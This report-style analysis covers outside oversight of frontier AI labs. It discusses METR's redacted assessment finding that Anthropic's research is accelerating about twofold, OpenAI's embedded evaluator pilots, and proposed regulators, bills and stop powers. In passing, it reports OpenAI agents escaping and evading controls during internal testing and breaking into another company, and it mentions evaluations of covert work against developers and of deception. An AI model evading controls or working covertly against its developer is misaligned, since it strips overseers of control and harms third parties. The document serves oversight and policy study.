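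Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the project from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which AI companies bill for use of their models), mostly for data analysis.

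METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how quickly it has risen since.

| Measure | Current pace, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
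| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A figure of 1.9 means that in one year Anthropic made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The overall judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal, so it does not show that the models are improving twice as fast at everything researchers do.

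METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the jump in late 2025.

Inside access made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument very hard to sustain. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of METR had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It is therefore difficult to accuse the evaluators of finding what they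 expected.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

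Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since a central estimate below two, with more room for error on the low side, is a reasonable basis for writing "not yet". But a reader would have thought the company was comfortably below the line, when its own staff thought it might have crossed it. No one could have discovered this by testing a released model.

The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for AI that accelerates research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying it looks as though Anthropic has crossed the threshold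 its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Because the policy is Anthropic's own, Anthropic decides whether that threshold has been crossed.

An evaluator without formal power can sometimes change what a developer says about itself. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report in May, it found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR then wrote an updated review based on changes that Anthropic planned to make, and expected the public report to follow. But revising an argument is much easier than delaying a model, and nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if accepting METR's conclusion meant not launching a model.

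### What a redaction notice tells a reader

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR disclosed at the top of the page that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

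The notice is useful because it shows that METR had reasons for its view beyond the index. Without it, readers might think METR had based a confident conclusion on an unreliable measurement, since the index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Other researchers can also see from the notice that the public evidence is not the complete case. The notice puts some pressure on Anthropic too, because each redaction now slightly reduces the company's credibility.

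But readers still cannot check one of METR's most important findings, which was that it saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so a reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow research cannot see why METR disagrees.

METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might reach a different conclusion but can't see the evidence. One honest witness would be enough if the hidden evidence were a simple count.

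Anthropic's reason deserves to be taken seriously, because details of how it speeds up research could help its competitors do the same, and METR's findings suggest that faster research is part of the danger. But the same details are commercially valuable, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company removed a passage to protect the public or to protect its lead. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Avoiding embarrassment is a less likely motive, since the main finding stayed in and may well appeal to investors.

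Formal rights are a poor guide to how much a company will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under much harsher terms. Anthropic could veto their whole review or delete any part of it, but it deleted nothing. However, evaluators who see more also learn more that a developer will want to keep private, and this review was fairly light. It was based only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen a great deal of raw data.

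Writing in a personal capacity before her employer's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks the field cannot develop such standards if it has to rely on experts' private judgement. The redacted November assessment clearly illustrates this problem, and also why a company might refuse to solve it by publishing everything.

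One compromise is to give the full text to a few people who don't work for the company's management. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the complete assessment and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also read the hidden evidence and report whether it agrees with METR, as with the back-checks in Gujarat.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

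| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and earlier versions, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the company's monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, logs of training and tests, monitoring records |
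| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, a large number of past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training | The internals of models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working for four months. The team plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

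Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but it weakens one of the best reasons for embedding evaluators, which is that an engineer may mention something odd that is not in any document. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

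Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The assessment runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

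Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about any such model. This is a serious gap because outsiders know the least about internal models, and the summer's worst incident happened during internal testing. A board committee will at least see the results. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

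Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call an independent evaluator. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to study OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety, and will publish some of their findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of an acquisition makes Goodfire an awkward choice to oversee OpenAI, even if its research is excellent.

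### How the arrangements measure up

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluations, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, so some of the people proposing the terms stood to work under them. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions.

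1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, control their own reports and do no other significant business with it. METR comes close at both companies, and so does Transluce. Goodfire is doubtful, and a large consulting firm such as Accenture would have to show that it sells Anthropic nothing else of importance.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does better here, with four. At Anthropic only METR has deep access.
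3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, terms and findings, with redactions limited to a few critical interests, and should be able to speak freely to the board. Both companies fall short on evidence. Transluce's direct route to a board committee is the best example of the last part.
4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering results, through lawsuits or loss of funding. Donations give METR some protection, though not against a developer that quietly declines to renew its access.
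5. Evaluators should get the access of senior employees who do similar work. Anthropic says it gives METR roughly this. OpenAI does not give it to Transluce or, by Apollo's account, to Apollo.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, ask seven questions about how to design an embedded assessment. The table compares their recommendations with the two companies' arrangements.

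| Question | GovAI's recommendation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, and alignment | Monitoring and security in March, later the pace of research | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
| How do they gather information? | With the access of comparable employees | Employee-like access | Selected models, records and staff |
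| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Ongoing since the October announcement | During agreed pilots |
| On what terms? | Agreed in advance, with independence and legal protection | No fee, and no veto over reports | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and extra access |
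| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | A detailed assessment without most of the best evidence | Two reports from Apollo, one from Transluce |
| Where do they take concerns? | To a senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | METR can publish them | Transluce can go to executives and a board committee |

Anthropic has given evaluators more access for longer, while OpenAI has used a wider range of evaluators. GovAI also wants developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and to report their progress. This would help with OpenAI's monitoring system, because OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws but METR hasn't checked.

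Four months with six people might be enough to answer a question about one part of one model, and Apollo's assignment at OpenAI seems to cover no more than that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on 4 December, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo has said that the terms do not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

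OpenAI replies that Apollo gets models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. It describes these agreements as a first phase and says it matches each evaluator's access to the needs of the assessment. But OpenAI, the company being evaluated, makes the final decision about what the evaluator needs. The principle would be sensible if the evaluator made that decision.

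Apollo had insisted that the agreement let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its pilot, and it used that right during the quarrel, while the pilot was still running. Without that right, the public might have waited until spring for a report with cautious conclusions and no explanation of why they were so cautious.

### Friends, guests and small teams

Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them, and he thinks the company mostly chose good evaluators. But he regards the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The voluntary arrangement is also a weakness, because a company that chooses to give access can withdraw it. Even if an evaluator's contract runs for another year, the developer can in practice revoke access by answering more slowly, narrowing the scope or failing to renew.

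Public promises give evaluators some protection. If Anthropic removed METR after a critical report, journalists who cover AI would notice. Gradual restrictions are less visible, so Transluce's plan to publish its rejected requests may protect evaluators more than a broad statement about independence.

Social ties are another worry, because AI safety is a small field and people move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Someone who shares friends and assumptions with the people they evaluate may go easy on them without noticing, as some bank examiners did. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules deal better with money and jobs than with friendship. However, an evaluator with no ties to the field might not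 know which questions to ask, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report does not seem lenient.

The teams are also very small. METR has six people at Anthropic, fewer than half the number the Federal Reserve has assigned to each of the largest banks. With hundreds of millions of transcripts to search, the evaluators can only sample. They can do that well if they choose where to look, so the scope of an agreement matters at least as much as the size of the team. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

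METR can publish its view that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, and Transluce can take a complaint to OpenAI's board, but neither can stop a training run. The Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader oversight, and Transluce writes that its work cannot replace other forms of accountability.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluation depends on staff who are willing to speak openly. OpenAI's staff may have reason to hesitate, because the company dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. The dismissals have led to a dispute.

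A developer and an evaluator can see the same conversation very differently. If an employee hands over material the company never agreed to share, the company has the same reason to object as any employer, and it would struggle to invite outsiders in if staff ignored the limits. If an employee frankly answers a question within the agreed scope, dismissing them would teach other staff to say as little as possible. It matters a great deal to the people involved which of these is closer to what happened at OpenAI, but the damage to candour doesn't depend entirely on that, because colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably share much less than they are allowed to.

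Existing protections do not clearly protect employees who speak candidly to embedded evaluators. The Evaluator Forum's conditions shield evaluators from retaliation and call for candid one-on-one conversations, but they don't address retaliation against the employees in those conversations. California and Illinois protect certain staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, but this may not cover someone who told a nonprofit. Apollo's rule on confirming employees' statements controls what Apollo may publish but doesn't establish what an employee may safely tell it. A developer could fix much of this by giving staff written permission to answer an embedded evaluator's questions on agreed subjects, and the evaluator could publish whether that permission exists.

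## Proposed regulators and inspectorates for frontier AI

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a training run, and they depend on the companies for access. Several proposals would change this, though none of the bodies they describe exists yet. Three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator, and Google has suggested an industry-funded standards body. Other proposals would license private auditors, send in investigators after an incident, or give outsiders a contractual right to stop a developer.

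### A federal regulator with its own examiners

The most detailed plan for a regulator is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks in five areas: weapons such as pathogens and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. A standing team like the Federal Reserve's would examine each developer's practices, and other officials would test the developer's models, including those used only by its staff.

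ARI separates judging whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might one day help judge compliance, but the government would always judge the framework's adequacy itself. This is a sensible protection against ritual compliance, since a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

If enough competent auditors emerge, each developer would eventually have two for every area of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. Their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between their reports would prompt a review. A similar set of changes made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. ARI doesn't assume that a market of competent auditors will ever exist, so government examiners would do all the work at first and some of it permanently.

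Every quarter, developers would also have to tell the government how much of their research AI has automated. They would report, for example, what share of their computing power goes to autonomous work and what share of the results a person checks. They would have to file a new report within four business days of a major change. These filings would mostly stay confidential, but officials would see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment.

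The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI would wait until the later years to review how well each part works. If the first review came at the end of year five, Anthropic, at its current pace, would have released about 40 leading models by then. The regulator would update its standards more often than that, but someone should also review the regulator itself much sooner.

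### Three bills, one department

The federal bills have become stronger since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act based developers' duties on their size and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. The three main bills in December leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

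| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

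The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. Officials would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the draft covers the period when OpenAI's agents escaped. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

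Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. At its current pace, Anthropic could release twelve leading models in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but would have few examiners to judge when one was necessary. A better sequence might be to hire examiners and give them access at once, then phase in the standards as officials learn enough to write them.

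All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The same conflict between promotion and regulation weakened the regulator of offshore oil drilling. If the AI regulator were outside Commerce, its director would not report to a secretary whose job includes promoting American AI exports, though political pressure would remain. The regulator could also be hard to staff, because a small testing centre would have to grow into an inspectorate of perhaps several hundred people and compete for them with the companies it inspects.

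Only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, so Congress has barely begun to consider it.

### Amodei's waiting period

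In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier as a whole and set a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI with less and less human work.

The newest idea is a speed limit, which would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, crediting Reuters). An investigation as long as OpenAI's, which took eight weeks, would finish within the proposed legal wait but six weeks after Anthropic's had ended.

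The 90-day wait does not by itself make anyone look for problems. It would work better if an outside team had to finish an agreed set of checks before the wait ended. It also starts too late to prevent problems during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents caused trouble.

Anthropic has already delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Still, people outside the company have responded coolly to Amodei's proposals, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

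One reason for suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic had quietly offered to lawmakers a few weeks earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would not have fixed the audits in Gujarat, where the factory's power to choose the next year's auditor was enough to compromise them. The draft would also override some state laws and allow the government to block a model only in narrow circumstances.

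### A body like the brokers' regulator

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how the proposed body would work. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to sell a model in the United States.

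Google's proposed body could pay better than a government agency and start work before Congress passes a law. The nuclear industry's own inspectors also show that peer oversight can work. But they were most effective when a public regulator had shown that it would close a plant, and Google's body would start without comparable backing. Thirty days before release is also too late to catch a problem in training or internal use.

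Nguyen and colleagues worry about how the plan would be funded. They compare it to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but critics think public members can come to side with the industry over time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each developer would commit its money and access together for several years so it could not quietly withdraw either.

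The ban on industry money for standards may be stricter than necessary, since the PCAOB writes US audit standards using a compulsory fee on companies. The multi-year commitment seems more valuable, because current embedded evaluators could lose their access at the next renewal.

Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, because models change so quickly. They are right that a single test result is not enough, but certifying processes again risks ritual compliance unless the body also checks that the processes work.

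The White House was reviewing a version of the plan in July. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports that many observers now expect it to fail or be fairly ineffective.

### Licensed auditors and regulatory markets

Private firms could also do most of the checking under a government licence. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk from cyberattacks, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let its clients miss the targets.

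Regulatory markets are appealing because a private regulator can change its tests in a week, whereas an agency may need a year to change a rule. A private regulator can also match a developer's salaries. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the UN's scientific panel lists regulatory markets among its options, and Leicht says a few states, including California, have adopted a version that relies on independent verification organisations.

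The weak point of this design is that developers choose their own regulator. A developer will prefer the private regulator that causes it the least trouble, as a bank can prefer a state charter to a national one. The government is supposed to prevent this by measuring results, but the results that matter most are disasters that have not happened yet, so a lenient regulator might have a perfect record for years. England's Legal Services Board shows how hard it can be to oversee an industry through other regulators. A lottery could assign each developer its regulator, but this would remove much of the competition that makes the idea attractive.

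Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which could help the public judge how much to trust an auditor's opinion. They think the top two are not feasible yet, so a law passed now could require the second level at most and set a date for deciding whether auditors can manage the third. If audits were not labeled by level, a developer could advertise a brief look at its documents as an independent audit.

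### Investigators for incidents

In aviation, one agency regulates and another investigates accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board can enter an accident site and obtain records, but it does not certify aircraft. This leaves it free to blame the regulator, as it did after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in 2024.

Leicht wants the US government to be able to send someone into an AI company who can "come back with a report on what happened". He would use outside evaluators such as METR for this instead of a new public agency. The evaluators would also keep a few people permanently inside each developer, who would read internal messages and logs and could contact officials directly.

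Leicht argues that the government lacks the expertise, and that a team built inside one department might be useless if another department wins control of AI policy. He also argues that developers' staff already trust the evaluators and would say little in front of the National Security Agency. Finally, he dislikes having officials sit inside private companies, which he compares to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

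Leicht's plan can start without a law. If something went wrong, a senior official would call the company and tell it to let the evaluators in. Leicht admits that this is "objectionable" and would prefer legislation, but he thinks companies preparing to sell shares will not risk a fight with the White House. He is probably right about that for now. But because access would depend on the official, evaluators would lose it if the official lost interest or had a friend at the company.

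The evidence best supports the plan as a quick first step. A government could easily require more time and better access than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack got in their six days at OpenAI. It would learn a good deal from each investigation even if it had no other powers over developers. However, capable evaluators are few, and Leicht accepts that officials would need enough expertise to check their work.

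### A contract with a stop clause

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to begin with steps they can take alone. A developer would publish who may approve or stop each major decision, and how long it takes to build and check a model. A contract would come next, and a law would make the arrangement permanent.

Under the contract, a team inside each developer would have the same access as an employee and be funded from a pool that all the developers pay into. The team would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. It could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the chief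 executive could not dismiss them.

The two published clocks need careful definitions because a developer could make either number look good. The building clock runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The checking clock measures how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose content the team fixed in advance. If building takes 20 weeks for one model and 12 for the next, while checking takes 10 weeks each time, checking goes from half the building time to more than four-fifths, although the reviewers are no slower. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the numbers as a warning and want the outside team to keep both clocks as soon as such a team exists.

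Starting oversight by agreement has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. The banks had a strong reason to cooperate, since a panic at one could quickly spread to the others. But an AI developer that signs a stop clause alone could lose customers to its rivals. It may also break the contract, and a court might take months to make it comply. The contract is therefore most plausible if several developers sign together, or if they expect a harsher law if they refuse.

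### The designs side by side

| Question | ARI's regulator | Google's standards body | Regulatory market | Leicht's investigators | Rosenbacke and colleagues' contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checkers? | Government, with some developer-chosen auditors later | A board with industry and public members, if it follows FINRA | Developers, from a licensed list | White House, from existing evaluators | Someone other than the developer |
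| Who pays? | Government for examiners, developers for private auditors through a fund | Developers | Developers | Perhaps government contracts | Developers, through a common fund |
| What may they see? | Models, safety practices and internal use | Models up to 30 days before release | Whatever the licence requires | Logs, messages and staff | What an employee sees |
| What may they publish? | Frameworks and yearly totals | Undecided | Depends on the licence | Reports go to the government first | Summaries of decisions and both clocks |
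| What may they order? | Penalties and an emergency stop | A bar on sale, once participation is compulsory | Compliance with the private regulator's rules | Nothing without the government | A stop to listed actions |
| Who reviews the body? | Government auditors, before it expires in year nine | Undecided | The licensing agency | The government, on no fixed date | A legislature, when law replaces the contract |

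### How a stop would work

Proposals that all promise a "power to block" differ greatly in what an official would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Before any release |
| SAFE AI draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| ARI | Named senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
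| Anthropic's draft | The government | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Rep. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |

The last entry comes from Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In Anthropic's draft, the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI's agents evaded controls and broke into another company, but nobody was hurt. To stop them under the draft, an official would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen, when OpenAI itself did not understand what it was seeing. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than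 it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Who has to prove the case may matter more than the wording. Under a licensing law, the developer must show that its model is safe enough, whereas under an emergency power, the official must show that the model is dangerous. Japan's new nuclear regulator was able to refuse a restart at Tsuruga because the plant's operator had the burden of proof. ARI uses both approaches. Its emergency orders need strong evidence, but if a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model stops until they agree.

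ARI is also the most specific about time limits. An emergency order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order then stays in force while the court conducts a fast review, but it ends after a fixed period if the court has not ruled. A ruling that upholds the order can be appealed in the normal way. If a month's delay costs a developer $300 million, a mistaken three-day order costs about $30 million, which is painful for the company but much easier for an official to risk than an order with no end date.

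Three days is very little time to gather evidence, though. METR and Redwood Research had twice as long at OpenAI and still could not examine everything they wanted to. An official who first hears about a problem on the day of the order will probably lose in court. Resident examiners would help because they could start collecting evidence weeks earlier. The fixed deadline for a ruling also gives the developer a reason to prolong the case, so delays the developer causes should not count toward it.

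A harder problem is that officials may fail to act when they have good reason to, as happened with the 737 MAX after its first crash and at Silicon Valley Bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues include "accountability for failing to exercise that capacity when required" in their definition of control. They propose that developers record, before each major decision, who is making it, who objected and how the decision-maker responded.

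The same rule would suit a regulator. A senior official who rejected an examiner's recommendation to stop would have to sign a written reason, which an inspector general could read after an accident. The review should judge the decision on what the official knew at the time. Otherwise officials would have a strong incentive to stop anything doubtful, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

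### Objections and replies

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) reasonably asks who would gain most from the rules that Anthropic's chief executive proposes. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a newcomer that had just reached ARI's threshold of $100 million in training costs would have to spend another 20% on top of that, while Anthropic would pay about 0.025% of its revenue. The threshold protects small firms, but it could hurt a company just as it becomes a serious competitor. Charging fees by size and adding duties gradually would reduce the problem. A developer that wants strict rules for selfish reasons may still be right about the danger.

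The objection developers take most seriously is competition with China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he opposes a general pause partly for this reason. Two waits a year of 60 to 90 days each would total four to six months, which could use up much of a lead. Not all of that time would be lost, though, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits. Inspection alone would delay developers far less than a speed limit. The objection is stronger against stops, since a foreign rival would not have to obey them. This is a reason to use stops rarely and to seek an agreement with China, but it does not justify leaving a dangerous model running.

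An overseer could also leak secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest deciding in advance which findings the public may read, which only the developer may read, and which the government must classify. Examiners could also test models on the developer's own computers, so that the regulator never holds a copy of the weights. The regulator would still have to protect its findings about every company's weaknesses, and no design entirely removes the risk of a leak.

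Political misuse is the objection with the most recent evidence. A president could use a formal stop power to punish a company that had criticised the government or help one that had donated money. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing undefined security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of models on unspecified criteria.

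Officials already pressure developers without a statute, and companies have few ways to challenge that pressure. A law with a written test, a deadline and review by a judge would give them more ways to do so. It would work only if it also limited informal pressure, because otherwise the White House could keep making phone calls and ignore the procedure. Giving the power to order a stop to a commission whose members serve fixed terms would also help, but the three main bills all rely on the Commerce Department instead.

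Many advocacy groups think a weak law is the greater danger. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Congress to make audits compulsory and to let the government rather than the companies set the standards. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

### Inspecting across borders

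A national regulator cannot inspect a developer in another country, and an agreement to slow down would need a way to detect violations. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development and cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Under the 1987 treaty on those missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the company genuinely wanted to slow down.

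Past treaties offer some evidence on who should inspect. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short project published by Uppsala University, coded 99 ways of verifying compliance in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among several countries, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did so in 26%, and an existing outside body did so in 21%.

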